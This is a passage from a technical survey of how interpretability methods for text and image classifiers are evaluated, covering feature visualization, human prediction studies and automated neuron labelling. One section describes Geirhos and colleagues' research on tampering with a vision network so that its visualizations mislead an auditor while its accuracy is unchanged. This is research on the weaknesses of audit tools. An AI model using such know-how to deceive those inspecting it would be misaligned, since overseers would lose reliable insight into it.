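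Single words could mislead as well. For a review of kitchen tongs, LIME's evidence for "positive" included "comfortably", from a sentence complaining that the handles *didn't* fit comfortably. LRP's n-grams had the best score on the abstracts, .17, partly because some of its evidence did not fit the prediction. For example, the CNN misclassified one computer science paper as physics, with a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for computer science. LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", and the participant confidently chose computer science. But participants in this task could not read the document, so the scores don't measure how much the evidence would help someone who could.

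### Switching filters off

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked people to judge filters and then acted on the answers. The judgements could thus be tested by their consequences. For each filter in a CNN, they made a word cloud of the n-grams that max-pooling had selected in the training texts, with larger type for higher values. Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each cloud and said which class it fitted. If their answer disagreed with the filter's weights in the final layer, the filter was a candidate for removal. With f as the 30 pooled values, the modified classifier computes

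p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

W contains the final layer's weights, b contains its constants, and Q is a matrix of ones with the same shape as W. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so setting a column of Q to zero switches off one filter. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then retrained the final layer on the original data and left the filters unchanged.

They first tested whether people could tell good filters from bad. They trained CNNs on only 500 Yelp reviews, so that some filters would be poor, and sorted the 30 filters into three groups of ten by the workers' scores. The F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was .732 for the original classifier. It fell to .676 without the top ten filters and to .710 without the middle ten, but rose to .743 without the bottom ten. On a task with four product categories, removing the bottom ten lowered F1 slightly, from .829 to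 .821.

The same procedure failed for recurrent networks, where a feature depends on the whole text and its word cloud is only a rough summary. On Yelp, removing the middle group of features hurt a recurrent network's performance more than removing the top group did. Rating how clear the word clouds looked might not have revealed this. For CNNs, the workers' answers were clearly informative about which filters were useful, but the experiment did not compare these answers with an automatic ranking, such as one based on the size of each filter's weights.

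In another experiment, a CNN learned to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses' and used gender as a clue. The bias measure was the gap between each gender's error rate and the overall rate, summed over men and women. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed about 11 of the 30 filters based on the workers' answers. The summed gap fell from .250 to .163 for false positives and from .338 to .149 for false negatives, while F1 dropped from .950 to .934.

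On a dataset of abusive messages, the workers' choices increased the bias, raising the gap in false positives from .232 to .303. Many of the filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably said that the word clouds for these filters indicated abuse, so the filters stayed. When one annotator removed every filter whose cloud involved gendered words, the gap fell to .205, but F1 also fell, from .783 to .743. The clouds correctly showed what the filters detected, and the workers named the right class, but they could not tell from this how a filter would affect the classification of a harmless message about girls.

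The last experiment used the posts about Christianity and atheism again. Many filters for atheism detected the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. Removing about 14 filters lowered F1 on similar posts from .853 to .828 and raised it on web pages about religion from .731 to .799. For sentiment classifiers trained on clothing reviews, the gain on reviews of other products was under one point. One filter that the workers rejected responded to "my … year old", which often occurs in positive reviews by parents but doesn't help much in classifying restaurant reviews. The experiments on bias and on new kinds of text included no control that removed the same number of filters at random, so part of the gain on web pages might come from the classifier being smaller.

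### Highlights for language models

Transformers have since replaced CNNs for most text classification. They combine each word's vector with those of other words across many layers, so a feature near the output no longer corresponds to one n-gram. The number of features also makes the word-cloud approach difficult. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that BERT-base, an early transformer, has 768 features before its final layer, and suggest switching off larger components rather than individual features.

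Methods such as LIME still work because they need only a model's outputs, and researchers still compare them by human preference. In *CafGa* (2025), people with no experience of such explanations first made their own with the tool. The study then measured approval by having participants choose the most helpful of three explanations, one made by a person and two by automatic methods. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used forward simulation on 20 texts from each of two datasets, and first had participants classify the texts without an explanation as a baseline. But the explanations showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so participants may have been able to read the answer from them.

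Some recent highlights are written by the model itself instead of being produced by an attribution method. In *HoT* (2025), a language model marks, as part of its answer, the facts in the question that the answer refers to. People checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights, and half of the answers were wrong. Highlights cut the checking time by nearly 25%, and participants recognised correct answers more often. *HoT* expects an overall gain in accuracy because language models are right more often than wrong, but this argument would not reassure someone who is looking for errors. It also cites an earlier finding by Ramírez and colleagues that poor highlights make people less accurate. Faster checking is no evidence that the marked facts determined what the model wrote.

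## Synthetic images that show what a convolutional unit responds to

A filter in a text CNN selects phrases that people can read, but a channel deep inside an image-classifying CNN responds to patterns of pixels that have no standard names. One way to find out what a channel responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most. But a photograph of a dog may also contain a collar and a lawn, and the channel might be detecting either of those instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* for optimising an image to activate the channel, because this separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it.

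### From noise to a picture

The basic method, activation maximisation, dates from 2009. It looks for the image x with the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, which for a channel is usually the average over all positions. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise. Backpropagation, which during training computes how to change a network's weights, now computes how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient ascent then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps. Without the penalty, the step is

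x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed, and after a few hundred steps the image usually activates the unit far more than any photograph does.

Without a penalty, the image also looks like noise. For example, a unit might multiply each of the 4,096 pixels of a small greyscale image, with brightness from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.02, which hardly anyone would notice, raises the activation by 4,096 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.82 if each change matches the sign of the pixel's weight. Brightening a patch of 100 pixels by 0.5, which anyone would notice, adds at most 0.5. Real units are not linear, but gradient ascent treats them as linear at each step, so it tends to produce faint speckle across the whole image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks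 with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, connect these patterns with adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier.

Two early methods reduce speckle in the synthetic images. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and the other blurs the image after every optimisation step. Both also weaken edges, which the unit may well respond to.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of striped waves. Each wave has a frequency (how fine its stripes are), a magnitude (how strong their contrast is) and a phase (where the stripes fall). The optimiser adjusts a set of numbers z, one for each wave, and the image is

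x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ adds up the waves and w contains fixed factors that are larger for coarse waves than for fine ones. Suppose that w is 10 for a coarse wave and 1 for a fine one, and that the unit is equally sensitive to both. A gradient step changes z ten times as much for the coarse wave, and multiplying by w turns this into a hundredfold difference in the image. Coarse shapes therefore appear long before speckle does. The optimiser can still reach every image, so the reparametrisation does not move the maximum. It changes which images the search finds first.

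They also maximised the *average* activation over randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of the image. Suppose that the signs of the weights in the 4,096-pixel example alternate like the squares of a chessboard. If the speckle moves by one pixel, every change is multiplied by a weight of the opposite sign, and the gain of 0.82 becomes a loss of 0.82. Over many shifts, the gains and losses cancel. However, a unit that responds to a shape 20 pixels wide loses little activation when the shape moves by one pixel.

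### MACO fixes the contrast

This method works on older CNNs such as InceptionV1 and VGG. Fel and colleagues report that it fails on newer networks no matter how many transformations one adds. They applied it to the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them instead of sliding filters over it. On average, the resulting images had much more high-frequency content than photographs do, a difference they did not observe with VGG.

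Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), makes excess high-frequency contrast impossible. It writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where r contains the magnitudes of the waves and φ their phases. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a large collection of photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases. The optimiser can slide the stripes until they line up to form an outline, but it can't make any of them stronger. The choice rests on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise, and no penalty term. It can also produce a transparency mask, which hides the parts of the image that had little influence on the activation during the optimisation.

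Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers assign the finished images to the intended class. VGG16 did so for 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, but only 20% of those made with the 2017 method. The MACO images were also closer to photographs on two other automated scores.

However, MACO's more photographic images fall some way short of the maximum score for the target class. On one transformer, they raised the score to about 5. Without the cropping and the noise, it rose to nearly 12, but the images looked less like photographs. Fel and colleagues also concede that a visualization might have to depart from the natural range of contrasts to reveal that a network relies on something spurious. For example, if a unit detects an unusually fine mesh, MACO may be unable to draw the mesh at full strength.

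### VITAL matches photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that MACO still filled its images with repeated patterns, such as many copies of the same object. Their method, VITAL, looks for an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For an output unit, the references are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of different photographs that activate it most.

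The comparison works by sorting. Suppose that a channel has four positions, with the values 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the synthetic image and 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0 in the references. VITAL pairs the largest value with the largest, the second with the second and so on, and computes the mean squared difference:

(0.4² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.055

Gradient descent then changes the image to reduce the loss, which is the sum of this number over several layers. Sorting discards location, so the object can appear anywhere. But an image with ten beaks produces many more high values than a photograph with one beak, so repetition increases the loss.

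Matching photographs brings back incidental details such as the collar and the lawn. If most photographs of a bird show grass, the channels that respond to grass will be active in the references, even though a unit that detects beaks may not use them. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the target unit before matching. They calculate relevance with LRP, the backward method that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested on text, so the accuracy of the image depends partly on the accuracy of LRP.

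Other researchers had used a generative model, such as a GAN, to make realistic pictures. Görgün and colleagues object that one can't tell which parts of such a picture come from the network and which from the generative model. A weaker version of this objection applies to VITAL, because a different set of reference photographs could produce a different picture of the same unit. But VITAL compares the photographs only through the network's activations, so details that the network discards before the matched layers don't affect the match.

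### Choosing the more activating photograph

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test such images on units inside a network. In its forward simulation task, participants saw two photographs, one from the top and one from the bottom of a channel's range of activations in InceptionV1, and chose the one that activated the channel strongly. They chose with the help of reference images, either synthetic ones made with the 2017 method or photographs with extreme activations. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct. Chance accuracy was 50%.

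| Participants | References shown | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82% | 92% |
| 23 | Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% |
| 23 | One strongly activating | 64% | 73% |

The ten participants in the first experiment were close to chance without references, so the synthetic images clearly helped. Photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average. People familiar with CNNs did no better than lay participants. It also made no significant difference whether the channels were random or hand-picked as especially interpretable, which reduces the worry that published visualizations are unrepresentative.

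On average, participants in this study rated the synthetic images as neither intuitive nor unintuitive, even though the images helped them answer correctly. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that someone had found the right photograph, and could not work out how.

The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test, since researchers want to explain how units behave on natural images. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but a participant can match one dog on a lawn with another and answer correctly whether the channel detects the dog or the lawn. The test images also came from the extremes of each channel's activation range, which makes the task easier than predicting responses to ordinary photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose them to estimate the best performance people could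 achieve.

### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), much the same team tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph mattered to a channel. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel detects dogs' eyes, for example, should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

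The study included more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowd workers and two experts, who were the paper's first two authors. The main comparison used five groups of 50 workers. Four groups each saw a different kind of reference: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references.

Workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference, and 60% without references. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no evidence that synthetic images show what causes a unit to respond better than photographs do. The experts, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers.

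Compared with chance, the synthetic images seem to have raised accuracy by 17 points, but the group without references scored 10 points above chance just by looking at the photograph and guessing. Two simple rules did better than that group. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, as did always choosing the one whose square covered the more uniform area. Participants with the best references beat these rules by about four points.

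Photographs also lost the lead they had in the earlier task, which suggests that some of that lead came from visual matching. The lead may also have disappeared because the occlusion task left little room for differences. Even the blurred photographs, which showed directly which patch mattered, helped no more than the others. A square may cover only part of a feature, and in some pairs the two copies differed little in activation. Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. Accuracy also varied considerably between channels, and for most it was close to chance or slightly above.

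### Newer methods and newer networks

Fel and colleagues used a version of the occlusion task to compare MACO with the 2017 method. They chose output units for 19 classes, such as "broccoli" and "peacock", from three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT). In a pilot with 42 people, participants without any visualizations were right 83% of the time, because the square that lowered the unit's activation less often covered only background. In the main study, Fel and colleagues therefore placed that square on an object of a different class or on another part of the same object.

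They recruited 191 people and assigned each to one of four groups, which saw images from the 2017 method, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or no visualizations. They excluded 17 people who scored significantly *below* chance. Random guessing would be expected to produce fewer than ten such scores, so some participants may have misunderstood the question and answered it in reverse.

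The odds of a correct answer were 2.0 times as high with masked MACO images as with no visualizations, and 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. If people had been right 60% of the time without visualizations, they would have been right 75% of the time with masked images and 79% with unmasked ones. With the 2017 method, the odds were about 1.3 times as high as with no visualizations, which was not a significant difference. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly either, so there is no sign that the mask helped.

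This is good evidence that MACO's images are more useful than the older ones for units of this kind. But a participant who recognised broccoli in the synthetic image only had to choose the copy in which the broccoli was easier to see, and the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. The study had no group that saw the class name. It also had no group that saw photographs, which were at least as helpful as synthetic images in both earlier experiments.

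Participants found the ViT hardest to predict. Their odds of answering correctly were about 40% lower with it than with ResNet50 and 30% lower than with VGG16. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that feature visualization becomes less informative as networks grow. However, the comparison combines all four groups, including the people who saw no visualizations, and the ViT's photographs may have been harder to guess. The statistical model also assumed that each method helped equally with all three networks. A model without this assumption fitted almost as well, so the results don't establish whether MACO helps less with transformers.

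Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with 58 participants in three settings and report that its images are more understandable than those of earlier methods. Understandable images are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but they may not be faithful. VITAL makes its image of a class resemble photographs of that class, so people would probably recognise it even if the unit responds to only part of what the image shows.

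In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger models are easier to interpret. They had people do the task of choosing the more activating photograph for nine models that differed in size, architecture and training data. None of the others was easier to predict than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old by then.

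Testing single units on people is expensive, so *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates the task. It replaces the participant with a computer model of how similar two images look to people, and uses the model to compare each test photograph with the references. A unit scores high if the strongly activating photograph reliably looks more like the strongly activating references. The scores agreed well with the earlier human results, and the researchers also checked the score's predictions on new participants. This agreement may not hold for new kinds of model, since the coherence score for topics also agreed with people at first but became misleading when researchers applied it to new kinds of topic model. The automated score also measures only how well visual matching works for a unit, so a channel that detects lawns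 could score well because all its photographs show dogs.

### Visualizations that have nothing to do with normal behaviour

The people in these experiments used visualizations of unaltered networks. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can be altered so that its visualizations are completely misleading while it classifies photographs as before.

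Geirhos and colleagues' first method relies on synthetic images being easy to distinguish from photographs at every stage of the optimization, from the initial noise to the finished picture. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, with 99.5% accuracy, and built it into InceptionV1 as a switch. The altered unit copies, for example, a feather detector when the input is a photograph and a doughnut detector when the input is synthetic. Gradient ascent uses only synthetic images, so the visualization shows a doughnut, although the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. They rearranged the visualizations of the whole output layer in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*.

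The second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added components that have no effect until the activation exceeds the highest value they had observed on photographs. Above that value, the components dominate the optimisation and direct it towards a picture the researchers chose. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units ended up with nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

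A company that wanted to hide something from an auditor might have a reason to tamper with a network like this, though few others would. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to rely on feature visualization when they audit a model that someone else trained.

They also looked for a similar split in an ordinary InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a visualization of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For ten classes, they computed the correlation between the activations that pairs of images produced in each layer, and rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs of different classes scored 0. Visualizations made with the 2017 method scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat produced activations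 about as similar to those from a photograph of a pizza as to those from a photograph of a cat. The similarity increased only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations "do not explain how neural networks process natural images". This goes somewhat further than their measurements, which show that synthetic and natural images produce different activations in most layers. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those with no influence on the "cat" unit. A synthetic image without a normal background will differ from photographs in many of these units, even if it activates the ones that matter for recognising cats. Comparing only the relevant units, for instance by weighting them as VITAL does, would be a fairer test. The experiment also covered only output units and one visualization method. VITAL would probably score higher, but partly because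 it makes intermediate activations resemble those of photographs.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization could be guaranteed to support predictions. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image. In the ideal case, feature visualization finds the images with the lowest and highest activation, x_min and x_max, and their activations, f_min and f_max. A person then uses these images and activations to predict f(x) for a new image x. The person can use any rule to make the prediction, and Geirhos and colleagues call this rule a decoder.

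One decoder always limits the error. It ignores the pictures and predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every image, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem states that no decoder can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For every unit f there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualization, on which the decoder's error for some image is at least

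(f_max − f_min) / 2

The proof works with very simple functions. In an example with one-pixel images whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1, visualization finds a unit's minimum activation, 0, at brightness 0.2 and its maximum, 1, at 0.8. One unit that fits this has an activation of 0 up to brightness 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.8 and stays there. Another starts to rise at 0.2, reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there. At brightness 0.5, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. Both units have the same visualization, so a decoder must make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

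The example also proves the second theorem, which says that a person cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Knowing that the function is piecewise linear or that it never decreases does not help, because both units have these properties. A person can predict the activation reliably if they know that the function is constant or that it is a straight line with a single input. Knowing a strict enough limit on how quickly the activation can change also helps them judge whether it is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

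InceptionV1's polysemantic unit for cats and cars is a mild example of the problem. Someone who saw only a picture of its highest peak, say a cat's face, would predict a low activation for a car. Olah and colleagues reduced this risk by producing several visualizations of the unit. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ elsewhere. The same argument applies to strongly activating photographs, so the evidence for preferring them to synthetic images comes from the experiments with people rather than from the theory.

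### Why correct guesses do not contradict the theorem

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, synthetic images let participants pick the right photograph 82% of the time, so the participants seem to have done what the second theorem rules out.

According to the theorem, no decoder can work for *every* unit, but one can still work for many of them. The participants' decoder was probably something like "if the picture shows feathers, photographs of feathers will activate the unit". This rule works for many units of an ordinary InceptionV1, but it would wrongly choose the doughnut photograph for a unit whose visualization shows a doughnut but which responds to feathers. A viewer cannot tell from the visualization alone which kind of unit it is.

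The theorem also sets a stricter standard than the experiment did. A decoder fails if it gets a single image badly wrong, even if no camera could produce that image. The participants saw only photographs from the two ends of each channel's activation range, and were still wrong in 18% of cases.

The percentage of correct guesses is therefore evidence about the units tested, on the kinds of photographs shown. How far it applies to other networks depends on how often ordinary training produces units that people misinterpret, which Geirhos and colleagues leave open. They found a hint that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the optimisation from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply it changed direction between its first steps. People had been better at predicting the units for which it turned less (a rank correlation of −0.36).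 But a second measure, of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to people's accuracy.

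## Verbal labels for filters and latent dimensions

People viewing a feature visualization have to decide for themselves what the unit detects, which takes too long to do for every unit of a large network. Since 2017, researchers have developed methods that label units with words automatically. Most of these methods record a unit's activations on a collection of photographs and look for words that describe the photographs, or parts of photographs, that activate it most.

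### Comparing activations with labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a collection of photographs already labelled with more than a thousand concepts. People had marked the pixels where each object, part or material appears, and a program had given each pixel a colour name. Textures and scenes had one label for the whole picture.

The method runs every photograph through the network and finds, for each channel, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold. To compare the marked region M with the region L that people labelled, say, "dog", it computes the intersection over union:

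IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over all the photographs with labels of the relevant kind. Suppose M covers 1 million pixels in total, dogs cover 1.5 million, and the two regions share 300,000. Their union is 2.2 million pixels, so the IoU is 0.14. The channel's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

This cut-off is low. Two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area, so most of a "dog" channel's high activations may fall on other things. Yet very common concepts can hardly pass it. If one colour covered 20% of all pixels, a channel active on 0.5% of pixels, all of that colour, would score only 0.5/20 = 0.025. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled channels but not how the networks ranked. Their analysis also keeps only the best label when several concepts pass, which hides polysemantic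 units. A channel that detects something outside the collection gets a poor label or none.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the 15 most activating image regions for each channel of AlexNet, an early CNN, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only channels for which workers had already accepted a human label (194 of 256 in the last layer), so they exclude the channels people found hardest to describe.

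Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether it makes sense to label single channels. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each channel with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%, even though a later layer can undo the rotation and no information is lost. By this measure, the original axes are more interpretable than random ones. Rotating the latent code of a VAE can leave the prior unchanged, but a CNN applies its activation function to each channel separately, which probably leads training to favor some axes.

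### Sentences, similarity scores, agents and sums

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase to describe each unit instead of choosing a label from a list. People wrote three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, saying what the 15 image regions that most activated the unit had in common. MILAN uses these descriptions to estimate p(d|E), the probability that a person would give description d to the regions E, and p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any unit. It then picks the phrase with the highest value of log p(d|E) − 0.2 log p(d), which favours specific phrases. For example, if "animals" has a probability of 0.05 both for these regions and in general, and "grass near animals" has 0.03 for these regions and 0.0001 in general, the scores are −2.40 and −1.66, so MILAN picks the longer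 phrase. On networks left out of training, MILAN's phrases were closer to people's descriptions than Network Dissection's labels were. But it described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit for dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs no human labels for the photographs. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors whose inner product is high when the image and text match. For each photograph i and each word j in a long list, it computes Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ, where Iᵢ is the photograph's vector and Tⱼ is the word's. It also records the unit's average activation on each photograph, and labels the unit with the word whose column in P is most similar to those activations. If the unit is active on the photographs that CLIP matches with "dog" and inactive on the rest, the label is "dog". But CLIP scores whole photographs,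 so if dogs and lawns usually appear together, CLIP-Dissect has little basis for distinguishing them, whereas Network Dissection uses the locations of the active pixels.

MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model that can also process images to run experiments on a unit. The model writes short programs that fetch the unit's most activating photographs, generate new pictures from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and measure the unit's response to each. To test whether a unit responds to the dog or the lawn in a photograph, it can replace the dog with a sheep and check whether the activation drops. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label units and prompts it for a conclusion after 25 rounds, and *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on its tools to find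 out which visual attributes a model relies on. Unlike the other methods, MAIA can refute its own first guess, but only if the language model proposes the right experiment.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a polysemantic unit with a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The predicted activation for a photograph x is

s(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x)

where cⱼ(x) is the probability that concept j is present and wⱼ is its weight. If a photograph shows a dog with probability 0.9 and a cat with probability 0.1, the prediction is 2.9. The probabilities come from class labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Because the explanation yields a number for every photograph, the paper can score it by its correlation with the unit's real activations. It can also put the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones and measure how much the output changes.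 This second test shows whether the part of the activation that the words miss matters to the rest of the network.

### A label can fit every top image and still be wrong

Most studies that asked people about such labels followed Bau and colleagues in showing the images that most activate the unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (later titled *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only *recall*, the share of activating images that fit the label, and not *precision*, the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit.

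Suppose that a unit has an activation of 1 for Dalmatians and 0 for everything else, and that 50 of 10,000 photographs show a Dalmatian. Three possible labels would fare as follows:

| Label | Photographs that fit it | Recall | Precision | Correlation with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4,000 | 100% | 1.25% | 0.09 |
| Dog | 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 0.21 |
| Dalmatian | 50 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

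A person shown the top 15 images and the word "animal" has to agree that the word describes all of them, even if it is too general. MILAN partly guards against such general labels by preferring specific phrases, but the test would not show whether this worked.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the unit responds strongly to Dalmatians and moderately to all other dogs, "Dalmatian" fits the top images perfectly but gives no hint of the moderate responses. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use the correlation over *all* images, as in the last column. For a unit with activation aᵢ on image i and a label with presence cᵢ, it is

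ρ = average of [(aᵢ − μₐ)/σₐ] · [(cᵢ − μ_c)/σ_c]

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. A label that is too broad lowers ρ, and so does one that is too narrow.

### Choosing which images to show

To compute ρ exactly, people would have to say for every image whether the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues used the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and paid $0.004 per judgement, including fees. With three raters per image, checking one label for one unit would cost $600.

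A random sample would be cheaper but would usually miss the concept. If 100 out of 10,000 photographs contain it, a sample of 90 will contain none about 40% of the time, and ρ is then undefined. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use *importance sampling*. They let SigLIP guess where the concept is present, and draw each photograph with a probability roughly proportional to the size of its term in ρ,

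q(xᵢ) ∝ | āᵢ · c̄ᵢ + 0.001 |

where āᵢ is the standardised activation and c̄ᵢ the standardised SigLIP guess. Photographs with a high activation and a probable dog come up often. To correct for this, the calculation gives a photograph that is 50 times as likely to come up as under random sampling one fiftieth of the usual weight. The expected result is the same as before, but far fewer judgements are needed to get close to it. In simulations and in a trial with real raters, importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about one thirtieth of the images. The risk lies in photographs where SigLIP overlooks the concept. They rarely enter the sample, and when one does, its large weight can upset the estimate.

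### When most of the marks are false

Raters also make mistakes. In the trial, Oikarinen and colleagues compared raters' answers with ImageNet's labels for five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and found an error rate of about 13%. This error rate matters for most concepts because they are rare. It would not matter much for a concept present in half of the images.

If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, a rater with a 13% error rate will correctly mark 87 of those 100 but also wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900. Only 6% of the rater's 1,374 marks are right. Even a unit that detected the concept perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.21 with these marks. On a plain count of marks, the perfect label would look no better than "dog" did for the Dalmatian unit.

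Asking more people and taking the majority helps, but costs more. Oikarinen and colleagues apply Bayes' rule instead. If α out of m raters say that the concept is present, η is their error rate and π is the probability of the concept before anyone has looked, the pooled probability is

c = π(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) / [π(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) + (1 − π) η^α (1 − η)^(m−α)]

With π = 0.01 and η = 0.13, a single "yes" raises the probability to 6%, and two "yes" answers from two raters raise it to 31%. If two raters disagree, it stays at 1%.

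The starting probability π can be the same for every image, or it can come from SigLIP. Using SigLIP brought the estimates to a given accuracy with about one fifth of the judgements, but it also makes the result depend heavily on SigLIP. When two raters both say "yes", the pooled probability is 98% if SigLIP's starting probability was 50%, but 4% if it was 0.1%, the lowest value allowed. When the two disagree, SigLIP's estimate determines the result. The formula also assumes that raters err at random and independently, so if two people both mistake a husky for a wolf, it counts their shared error as confirmation.

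### A thousand labels for 720 dollars

Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five labelling methods on 100 random units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, for a total of 1,000 unit-label pairs. Raters saw 15 photographs at a time and selected those that contained, for example, a ground beetle. They never saw the unit's activations, so they could not simply approve of an explanation. Each pair cost $0.72 to evaluate, with two raters for each of 90 images, and the whole study cost $720. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that random sampling and simpler pooling would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy.

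The methods included MAIA, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations. INVERT picks the class or group of classes that best separates a unit's high activations from its low ones, and Describe-and-Dissect has ready-made language models describe the most activating images. The average correlations were:

| Method | ResNet-50, same prior for all images | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, same prior for all images | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
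|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | .178 | .211 | .151 | .238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | .150 | .182 | .123 | .186 |
| INVERT | .126 | .164 | .077 | .121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | .158 | .166 | .067 | .090 |
| MAIA | .122 | .131 | .094 | .152 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. To keep the comparison fair, each method could use only one concept, so Linear Explanations did not use the sums of concepts it is named for. Oikarinen and colleagues think it won because it alone fits the whole range of activations, whereas most of the others focus on the highest ones.

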